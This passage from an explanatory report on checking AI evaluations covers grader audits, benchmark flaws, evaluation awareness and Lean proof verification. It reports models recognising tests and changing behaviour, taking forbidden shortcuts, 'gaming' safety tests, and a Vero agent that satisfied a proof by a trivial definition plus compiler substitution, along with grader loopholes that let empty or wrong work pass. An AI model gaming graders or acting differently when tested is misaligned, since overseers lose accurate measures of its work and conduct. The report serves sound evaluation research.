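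In a second experiment, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on the hidden subtask to learn how scores on it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. His model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask accounts for about 70% of the gap between their average errors.

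The approach is promising but unproven for verdicts that name a broad construct such as reasoning. All the questions were multiple choice, so the model can't separate an ability from skill at multiple-choice tests. The approach also needs scores for many systems on many benchmarks, which a company with one assistant doesn't have.

### Comparing the score with real outcomes

The most direct check compares the score with the outcome it stands in for. For a coding benchmark, one such outcome is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR examined this and found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

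The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, with fixes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which fixes came from AI, and it mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher on average than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

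The adjustment treats the maintainers as a grader that accepts 68% of good fixes and no bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad fixes, the true gap is wider than 24 points. The adjustment also assumes that they are equally hard on good fixes from people and from AI, but they could be harder on either.

The reasons for rejection show two problems with using tests to judge whether work is acceptable. Some fixes were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests didn't check, a gap known as construct under-representation. As OpenAI points out, such tests are meant to validate one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. Other fixes broke unrelated code or didn't resolve the issue, so the tests produced false accepts even as a check that the code works. The tests seem to rarely reject valid fixes. Maintainers also reviewed failing fixes for 27 issues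 and found a valid one for only one issue, although METR had not chosen these at random. Passing the tests therefore seems nearly necessary for acceptance, but far from sufficient.

The choice of outcome can change a headline claim. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The tests can still be useful for comparing models, but a 60% score on them doesn't mean that a project could merge 60% of a model's fixes.

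### Whether behaviour in a test stands for behaviour in use

Even well-chosen tasks can mislead if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how reliably models recognise evaluations and how easy each benchmark is to recognise as a test.

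The latest figures on how often models recognise a test come from an OpenAI study of November 2026, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test than in real use, although the usual fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Their success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified its aim in their reasoning, and in 22.8% where they mistook it for a test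 of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that test scores always overstate how well models behave in real use.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was considering whether it was being tested.

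Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8. But these findings may not hold for the next model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one deliberately tempting task. Test recognition can also spread quickly. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety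 tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly the level of American models within months.

The company's archived questions look more natural than an invented scenario, but its test has to simulate the refund system. Infobae notes that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the assistant is being tested, even when the test is built on real conversations. A perfect judge can't fix this, because it grades only the answer the assistant gave in the test. A better remedy is a trial on live questions, in which the assistant drafts replies using the real systems and staff approve each reply and each refund before it goes through.

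## Testing graders that are programs

The company can catch refunds that the assistant announces but never issues by adding a programmatic grader, a short program that reads the payment records after each test conversation. But that program can have faults, so the company needs evidence that it works.

The most direct evidence of whether a grader works comes from running it on test candidates, which are outputs the tester knows to be correct or incorrect because she made them. The grader must pass the reference solution and fail an attempt that does nothing. It must also fail near misses, which are wrong by one small step, and pass correct variants, which differ from the reference solution but still do the task.

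Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a fixed procedure in *Veritas*. They had built a system in which a coding agent writes graders. Before comparing its graders with the official ones of well-known benchmarks, they had to find out which official graders were reliable. They argue that neither a grader's source code nor leaderboard scores can show this, so someone has to run the grader on work of known quality.

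### A refund with one wrong argument

Suppose a customer returns a pair of headphones within the normal period. Her order also included a $15 case, which she is keeping. The assistant should look up the order, refund the $79 she paid for the headphones, and close the ticket. The company's first version of the grader passes the assistant if the order has a refund and the ticket is closed. The company tests it with seven candidates:

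| Test candidate | What the assistant does | Correct grade | Grader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Looks up the order, refunds $79, closes the ticket | Pass | Pass |
| No action | Nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Near miss: wrong argument | Refunds $94, the price of the whole order | Fail | Pass |
| Near miss: missing step | Refunds $79 but leaves the ticket open | Fail | Fail |
| Near miss: repeated step | Refunds $79 twice | Fail | Pass |
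| Correct variant | Looks up the order twice before the refund | Pass | Pass |
| Correct variant | Closes the ticket before issuing the refund | Pass | Pass |

The grader makes two false accepts. If the company adds a check for a refund of $79, the grader will reject the $94 refund but still pass the double one, because the first of the two refunds satisfies the check. The check has to require exactly one refund, of exactly $79. The grader passes both correct variants, but they would expose a grader that compares the assistant's actions with a stored list and fails correct work done in another order.

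### The five gates

Zhang and colleagues trust an official grader on a task only after it passes a series of checks, which they call gates:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution in the tester's own set-up.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a grader that always returns the same grade.
3. When the tester deletes one of the grader's checks, at least one candidate exposes the deletion.
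4. A person investigates every candidate whose grade differs from the intended one, and decides whether the grader or the candidate is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same grades.

The third gate tests the candidates as much as the grader. If the company deletes the ticket check, the candidate that leaves the ticket open will pass, which exposes the deletion. Without that candidate, every grade would stay the same, and the company would have no evidence that the ticket check had worked. Programmers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to check whether their unit tests would detect a bug.

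The fourth gate matters because damaging a correct solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers made candidates by cutting the reference script short or corrupting its output files. The official tests accepted 44 of these 133 candidates. People examined the 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement. In some, the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 were false accepts, and they affected 6 of the 33 tasks tested.

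The first gate removed half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks from the audit. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks and got no verdict on 10, and one task's environment would not build. Zhang and colleagues attributed these failures to their own set-up and excluded the tasks without counting any defects. They are probably right about most of them, but a task whose grader was too strict to accept the reference solution would also have been excluded, so the exclusions may hide some false rejects.

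### What the gates exposed

Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. On 89 tasks, the grader graded every candidate correctly. On another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. It rejected 53% of the near misses on an average task in this group, so an agent that skipped one required step or got one argument slightly wrong would pass about half the time.

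On the remaining 24 tasks, all about airlines, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On one of these tasks, the grader also checks the agent's messages for required information. The other 23 have no further check, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The company would face the same problem when a customer asks for a return that the policy forbids, because a correct refusal and no response both leave the payment records unchanged. The grader would have to check for something that only a proper refusal produces, such as a message explaining the policy.

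No τ²-bench grader rejected a correct variant. This is weak evidence that the graders accept all good work, because the variants added only something harmless, such as an extra look-up. A more inventive solution can still fail, as Claude Opus 4.5's flight booking did.

Zhang and colleagues had an LLM agent read the roughly 43,000 lines of grader code for Agents' Last Exam and propose faults. It reported 723. A second agent tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. The researchers then tested 70 of these by running counterexamples against the real graders, and the tests confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks. The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks. One grader checks a data-processing job by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown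 customer". Another searches the text of a statistical script for five patterns and passes a script that replaces patients' survival times with random numbers.

Even carefully written graders have gaps. Zhang and colleagues consider the graders in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the strongest they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference solution still got full marks after the researchers removed one block of its changes.

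The same method works on LLM judges. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, has one judge for all 500 tasks the researchers tested. When they gave the judge identical input twice at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40. A program that compared the numbers would apply the tolerance the same way every time.

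### Tests that require one particular solution

Near misses can only reveal false accepts. To find false rejects, someone has to examine correct work that failed, as OpenAI did in two audits of coding benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the whole benchmark.

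In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the original programmer wrote but the task description never mentions, so they crash on a correct fix that gives its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task describes a missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate problems, so models that made the requested fix still failed. Another 5.1% had other faults.

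OpenAI says explicitly that these tests reject correct work. The same benchmark also has tests that accept wrong work, and Zhang and colleagues cite another audit that found them in 26 of the 500 tasks.

METR's maintainers found hardly any valid fixes among the failures, but this need not contradict OpenAI's finding. The maintainers judged particular fixes that had failed, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject a valid fix if someone wrote one. OpenAI also looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests are most likely.

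A test with hidden requirements favours models that have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned which release of the software had introduced the parameter. An equally capable model that wasn't trained on the release notes would probably fail, so the grader could rank the two models incorrectly.

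OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then checked the flagged tasks in two separate reviews. In one, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

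This audit found that some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, so good work could fail. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. The agents judged insufficient coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4%, so most of the broken tasks had some other main fault.

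The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, which is OpenAI's lower figure, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or benefited from lenient tests. A high score is therefore not evidence that a benchmark's tests are sound.

### Faults in the reference answers

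Testing a grader with its reference solution assumes that the reference is right. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this assumption failed during the construction of ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents repair software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from public specifications. The team logged 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model.

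Some of the graders required more accuracy than the prescribed method could deliver. The reference program passed, but it shared assumptions with the grading formulas, so its passing was not evidence that an agent following the instructions could pass. The researchers therefore added an "achievability probe", in which they solved every case exactly as the specification prescribes and recorded the remaining error. The probe found four tolerances that the prescribed methods didn't meet, and the researchers deleted one case. This check is easy to run on any grader with a numerical threshold, and it needs no AI model.

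The second check compares the models' answers with one another. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, because the reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference, because the reference program contradicted an example in the specification. Comparing the grader with that program would not have revealed the mistake, because the program had also generated the expected answers. Liu and colleagues recommend working out a few answers by hand and storing them with the task.

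Agreement among models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In one case, four attempts agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the task had repaired a badly formed polygon before measuring its area, and the grading program had not, so they measured different areas. Models may also share a mistake, especially if they learned from similar data.

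Other graders could easily make the same two false accepts. One came from a rule that an attempt passes if it succeeds on at least 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 successes were enough, so an attempt got full marks even though the grader had proved one of its circuits wrong. A percentage threshold makes sense for noisy measurements, but an attempt with a proven fault should fail the criterion.

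The other false accept came from a task to write a fluid-flow simulator. A 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything. It evaluates formulas printed in the specification and reports zero for an error measure that the grader should have calculated from the program's output. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by renaming one output in a copy of a model's attempt, after which every check passed. The three strongest models had written real simulators, but their scores didn't depend on it, and Liu and colleagues retracted an earlier claim that the scores proved otherwise. The company's refund problem has the same cause, since a grader that accepts the assistant's claim to have issued a refund is grading the assistant's own report.

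### Changes nobody asked for

A correct refund must also leave everything else unchanged. Programmers call this requirement the frame condition, and they call the requested result the postcondition. A near miss that omits a step or changes a value tests only whether the grader checks the postcondition.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the graders of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs by hand, then inspected the saved data separately before the official grader ran, to tell harmless edits from harmful ones.

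The graders rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other 9 were correct after all, because the field that Abrich left blank already had the requested value by default. The graders also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with a different amount or recipient.

But the tests missed some unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. When Abrich repeated the last request, the tests still passed the run because they match requests by recipient and counted the duplicate as the same request. Across 48 tasks, Abrich confirmed six false accepts of this kind, from two of the 16 templates that generate the tasks. In another 33 passing runs, repeating the last action added no recorded change, so most of those repeats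 may be harmless.

Agents make this mistake unprompted. In 29 of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same request twice. All 29 runs failed the tests, so none benefited from the loophole. But none of them were on the affected tasks, and nobody knows how often agents repeat requests there.

WorkArena has a check for unrequested changes, but it can miss them. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs with an extra field filled in. When it ran after every field entry, it caught most extra fields but still passed all eight runs with an extra text or reference field filled in just before submission.

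Both repairs were simple. For AppWorld, Abrich added a required count to each affected template, such as one new request per coworker who owed money. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs, as well as 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, which the repaired test did not catch. For WorkArena, storing the flag outside the page let the grader catch every extra field in the test.

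A more general remedy is to compare the whole database with the expected final state, which would catch the double refund and any other unintended change. The company would have to exclude fields that can differ between correct runs, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

### Checking one grader against another

Known candidates are harder to make for tasks on live websites, where pages change and products sell out. Another option is to regrade real attempts with a second grader and study the disagreements. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* with the Universal Verifier, an LLM-based grader that writes a rubric for each task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They compared it with three web benchmarks' own graders, at least two of which are also LLM judges. The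 Universal Verifier gives an outcome grade, for whether the user got what she wanted, and a process grade, for whether the agent did its part well even if something like a login page blocked it.

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own grader | Universal Verifier, outcome | Universal Verifier, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
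| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 64.9% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 63.5% |

The benchmarks' own graders report more successes than the outcome grade in every row, by 13 to 37 points. But on WebTailBench, and for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, their totals are close to the process grade. Part of the gap may therefore come from defining success differently. That can't explain all of it, because the graders agreed with the process grade on only 67% to 76% of individual attempts in those three rows.

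The Universal Verifier also makes mistakes. On two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, it rejected 32% and 31% of the attempts that people judged successful, and accepted 1% and 8% of those they judged failures. Adjusting for these errors would raise Fara-7B's outcome rate on WebTailBench from 23.2% to roughly 33%, so the benchmark's own grader would be about 6 points too generous instead of 16. On Online-Mind2Web, the same adjustment lowers the rate from 15.8% to about 13%, which widens the gap with that benchmark's own grader. These estimates are rough because people labelled only 140 attempts in one set and 106 in the other. But the size of a disagreement between two graders is weak evidence of either one's accuracy until people have labelled some of the same work.

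### Why the audits found opposite errors

| Audit | What the auditors started from | Errors they found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct solutions, mostly altered to make them wrong | Mostly false accepts |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Problems that a strong model often failed | False rejects |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Tasks flagged from instructions, tests and attempts | Both, with false rejects probably more common |
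| Liu and colleagues | Discrepancies found while building and auditing a benchmark | 24 false rejects, 2 false accepts |
| Abrich | Correct runs, edited by hand | False accepts only |
| Rosset and colleagues | Real attempts, with a second grader as the standard | Mostly false accepts |

Much of the difference comes from which solutions the auditor starts with. An auditor who damages correct solutions can find only false accepts, while one who studies rejected solutions will mostly find false rejects. Large automated audits tend to find false accepts because a program can delete a line from a thousand solutions in minutes, but writing a valid solution with a different design takes skill.

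The kind of error a grader makes also depends on where the grader came from. The SWE-bench tests check one particular change, so they often fail other valid solutions. The graders in Agents' Last Exam check a few properties of a complicated result, so a result can pass with errors in the parts they don't check. Of the 158 faults in these graders that survived refutation, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

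Graders written by AI agents seem to make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench, those written with Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Agents sometimes guessed an exact answer that the task left open, and the grader then failed correct work. If a coding agent writes the refund checks, the company should test them on many different correct solutions. Having several people solve each task independently would produce more varied solutions than adding a look-up to the reference solution.

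### Why passing the gates is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call their certification necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only the candidates they built. They tested 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the reference fix, an empty fix, and, where possible, the reference fix with one line missing. All but two tasks passed every gate. Yet OpenAI counted at least 82 flawed problems in the same benchmark, and the 140 tasks probably include at least one of them. A test that requires the function name `get_annotation` accepts the reference fix and rejects an empty one, so it can pass all five gates. Only a correct fix with a different function name would expose the flaw, and the candidates included none.

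Deleting checks shows whether the candidates exercise the existing checks, but not whether a check is missing. AppWorld's tests caught every omission and wrong value that Abrich planted, but passed the duplicate payment requests because no check counted them. The candidates also come from people trying to do the task, or to get it slightly wrong, while a system in training may search for outputs that exploit the grader. Only a proof can cover every possible output, and it covers only the properties that someone has stated.

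The results also don't give error rates for real work. A grader that catches 53% of near misses doesn't necessarily have a specificity of 53%, because the tester chose the near misses and the assistant's real mistakes may be easier or harder to detect. If most of those mistakes are refunds the assistant never issued, the grader will catch nearly all of them, but if most are refunds for slightly wrong amounts, it may miss many. The company can use known candidates to find and fix faults in its refund check, but to estimate how often the check is wrong, it has to compare the grades with reference labels on a sample of the assistant's own attempts.

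## Proving a grader sound, and what the proof leaves out

Testing a grader on known candidates can miss errors, but for some graders a proof can rule them out. A grader is sound if every output it passes is correct, and complete if it passes every correct output. A sound grader has a specificity of 100% and a complete one has a sensitivity of 100%, regardless of which system produced the outputs.

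A grader can easily achieve either property alone, by failing everything or passing everything. People who grade formal proofs usually put soundness first. In a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, Rute (2025) proposed a tool that compares a submitted proof with a reference theorem. He would let it reject some valid proofs it couldn't handle, but he wanted Lean's developers to treat any false accept as seriously as a bug in Lean's core.

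### A checker for prime factors

Suppose a task is to find the prime factors of 1,001, which are 7, 11 and 13. A grader that only checks whether the numbers in the answer multiply to 1,001 would accept "7 and 143", although 143 is 11 × 13. The grader becomes sound if it also checks that each number is prime, meaning that it is greater than 1 and no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it.

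To prove soundness, suppose the grader accepts a list of numbers for some target n. The first check guarantees that they multiply to n, so we only need to show that each one is prime. Suppose one of them, p, is not. Then p = a × b, where a and b are both greater than 1 and a is no larger than b. So a × a is at most p, which means a is no larger than the square root of p. But then the second check would have found a and rejected the list. Every number on the list must therefore be prime.

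The grader is also complete. The primes in a correct list multiply to n, and none is divisible by any integer from 2 up to its square root, so the list passes both checks regardless of its order.

The proof doesn't depend on where the answer came from. It holds for a lucky guess, a memorised answer, and the output of a model trained against this very grader. But it covers only the procedure, and the program that implements it may have bugs. For example, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at about 18 quintillion, so a program using it could accept large numbers whose true product isn't n. The proof also assumes that 1,001 was the number somebody wanted to factorize.

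### What Lean guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean extends this approach to any claim someone can state formally. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the project. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this design lets users verify a proof without trusting the much larger software that helped write it. An AI system can therefore search for a proof by any method.

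The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking. The strictest is for proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

| Check | What it adds | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The axioms and imported libraries, and the meaning of the statement |
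| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs in earlier theorems, and axioms the author invented | The authors of the libraries, and the meaning of the statement |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs, which exposes code that bypassed the kernel | That no imported code tampered with the computer or with how Lean reads the statement, and the statement's meaning |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, compares its theorem with a trusted copy, and can run a second, independent checker | Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox, at least one of the checkers, and the meaning of the statement |

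Several of these trusted parts failed in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The bug worked even against comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The independent checker nanoda didn't share it, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda, so a second checker protects better against accidents than against a determined attacker.

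The axioms also need checking, because Lean lets users declare new ones. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents write programs and prove them correct in Lean. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms unless a task's curator approves others. Its grader rejected 368 results for using different ones. Most of these proofs ran a calculation as compiled code and added an axiom that trusts the result. At least one of the rejected claims was true, so the rule gives up some completeness to protect soundness.

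Software outside the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploits a bug in a function for cutting up text. A verified program also depends on software that nobody verified. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes feeding many malformed files to a ZIP program written and verified in Lean. This exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash the ZIP program through a part the proofs didn't cover.

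### A theorem that did not mean what its authors intended

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement. *Adversarial inputs* warns that a correct checker won't stop someone from changing a definition deep in a project, where no reviewer will look.

Ye and colleagues found a subtler version while developing Vero. One task asked an agent to write a function that returns the length of the shortest path through a network, and to prove that no path is shorter. The agent defined the function as the length of the shortest path if one exists, and zero otherwise. Lean allows this definition even though it gives no way to calculate the answer. The agent then told Lean's compiler to substitute an ordinary path-finding algorithm whenever someone ran the program.

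Ye and colleagues meant the theorem to show that the program finds cheapest paths. The agent proved only that the lowest cost equals itself, and nothing about the code that would run. The kernel was right to accept the proof, which broke no rule about axioms. Testing wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the program matched the reference on 20,440 generated networks. A stricter specification (a formal statement of what a program must do) wouldn't help, since the function is the right answer by definition. The grader now rejects any submission that uses the compiler instruction.

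A program can also genuinely satisfy its specifications and still be too slow to use. In another task, assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, three of the agents replaced the reference algorithm with one that tries every possible assignment. They proved that it met all 19 specifications, which covered the program's results but not its speed. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would have to try about 2.4 quintillion assignments.

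### Letting agents prove that the task is wrong

A specification can also require something false or impossible, in which case an honest agent fails and the grader counts the failure against the agent. Vero therefore accepts proofs that the task is defective. Agents can write these proofs because each specification is a statement about any implementation an agent might supply, so they can prove things about one implementation or about all of them.

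| Defect | What the agent must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference fails | The reference implementation doesn't satisfy all the specifications | An operation on two strings of bits should keep the length of the first, but the reference shortens it if the second is shorter |
| A specification is unsatisfiable | No implementation satisfies it | A specification for a sorted list had to hold for any way of comparing items, even one that gives the same answer for every pair |
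| Specifications conflict | Each specification in a group is satisfiable alone, but no implementation satisfies the whole group | One specification required a decoder to accept "=" as padding, and another required it to reject "=" |

The company's rules could conflict in the same way. If one rule guarantees a full refund within 30 days and another forbids refunds on opened headphones, no reply can satisfy both when a customer returns an opened pair on day 10.

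The audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of Vero's 43 software projects, along with six groups of conflicting ones. The defective specifications were 1.4% of the 2,705 total, but a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. Before the repairs, an honest agent working with the reference code could not have solved any of the nine. Most of the defects came from mistranslated definitions (18, of which 16 were in one project) or missing conditions (17).

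People still had to judge every finding against the original software, and a second AI auditor caught a mistake in one of their first repairs. The audit also can't detect a specification that is too weak. "Never refund a negative amount" is satisfiable, consistent with other rules, and true of any sensible refund program, yet it permits the $94 refund. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on manual review. For ordinary work, a wrong statement seems a bigger risk than a flaw in the kernel, because a statement can be wrong without anyone trying to cheat.

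### What Lean settles about OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible problems in some of the others. The next day, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

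If a Lean proof survives the checks described above, readers don't need to search its steps for sign errors, but they still need to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the manuscript's claim. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

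It matters who checks the statements. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, OpenAI wrote that it had helped to formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. That helps, but OpenAI has an interest in the results, so someone else should compare the statements too. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs sensibly divides the work between people, who review each problem before it enters the benchmark, and comparator, which grades the solutions.

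### Certifying informal reasoning

Most answers never get a formal proof. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, check reasoning in ordinary language but require a stated justification for every step, as in a formal proof. A language model rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem, and LLM judges check each change. If a step divides by x, for instance, an earlier state should establish that x isn't zero. The system certifies the answer if every step passes, and otherwise tries some repairs before it declines to certify it.

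Theoria attempted 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and certified 105 answers, a coverage of 56.8%. Of the certified answers, 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% interval 84.5% to 95.4%). Saldivar and Slivinski also report a precision of 100% if defensible disagreements with the key count as correct. The lower figure is safer because LLMs decided what was defensible, and when a panel of four LLM judges reviewed the nine mismatches, it consistently sided with the key on one of them.

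The 91.4% looks less impressive given that the underlying solver got 83.8% right with no checking. Theoria certified its answers to 97 of the 155 questions that the solver had answered correctly, and declined 22 of the 30 that the solver had got wrong. That is a sensitivity of about 63% and a specificity of about 73%, so J is only 0.36. These figures are approximate because Theoria sometimes asks the solver for a new answer. Two LLM judges that only gave each answer a confidence score did about as well. Of the 105 answers each judge rated highest, 97 were correct for one judge and 98 for the other.

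The step-by-step format did help judges catch planted errors. Theoria's judges caught 90 of 95 flawed proofs, while a judge that read each proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from proofs with hidden premises, where Theoria's judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors. This is good evidence that writing out each change exposes unstated assumptions. However, Saldivar and Slivinski didn't test Theoria against a system trained to fool its judges.

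### When declining is worth the cost

A grader can usually raise its precision by certifying only the answers it rates most reliable, but its coverage then falls. In the extreme case, it could certify one easy answer and have perfect precision. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured the trade by running Theoria on smaller, openly available models. These are the results for the configuration they call "strong":

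| Questions | Correct with no checking | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56.3% | 87.6% | 35.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.9% | 94.7% | 21.1% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 96.7% | 98.5% | 86.7% |

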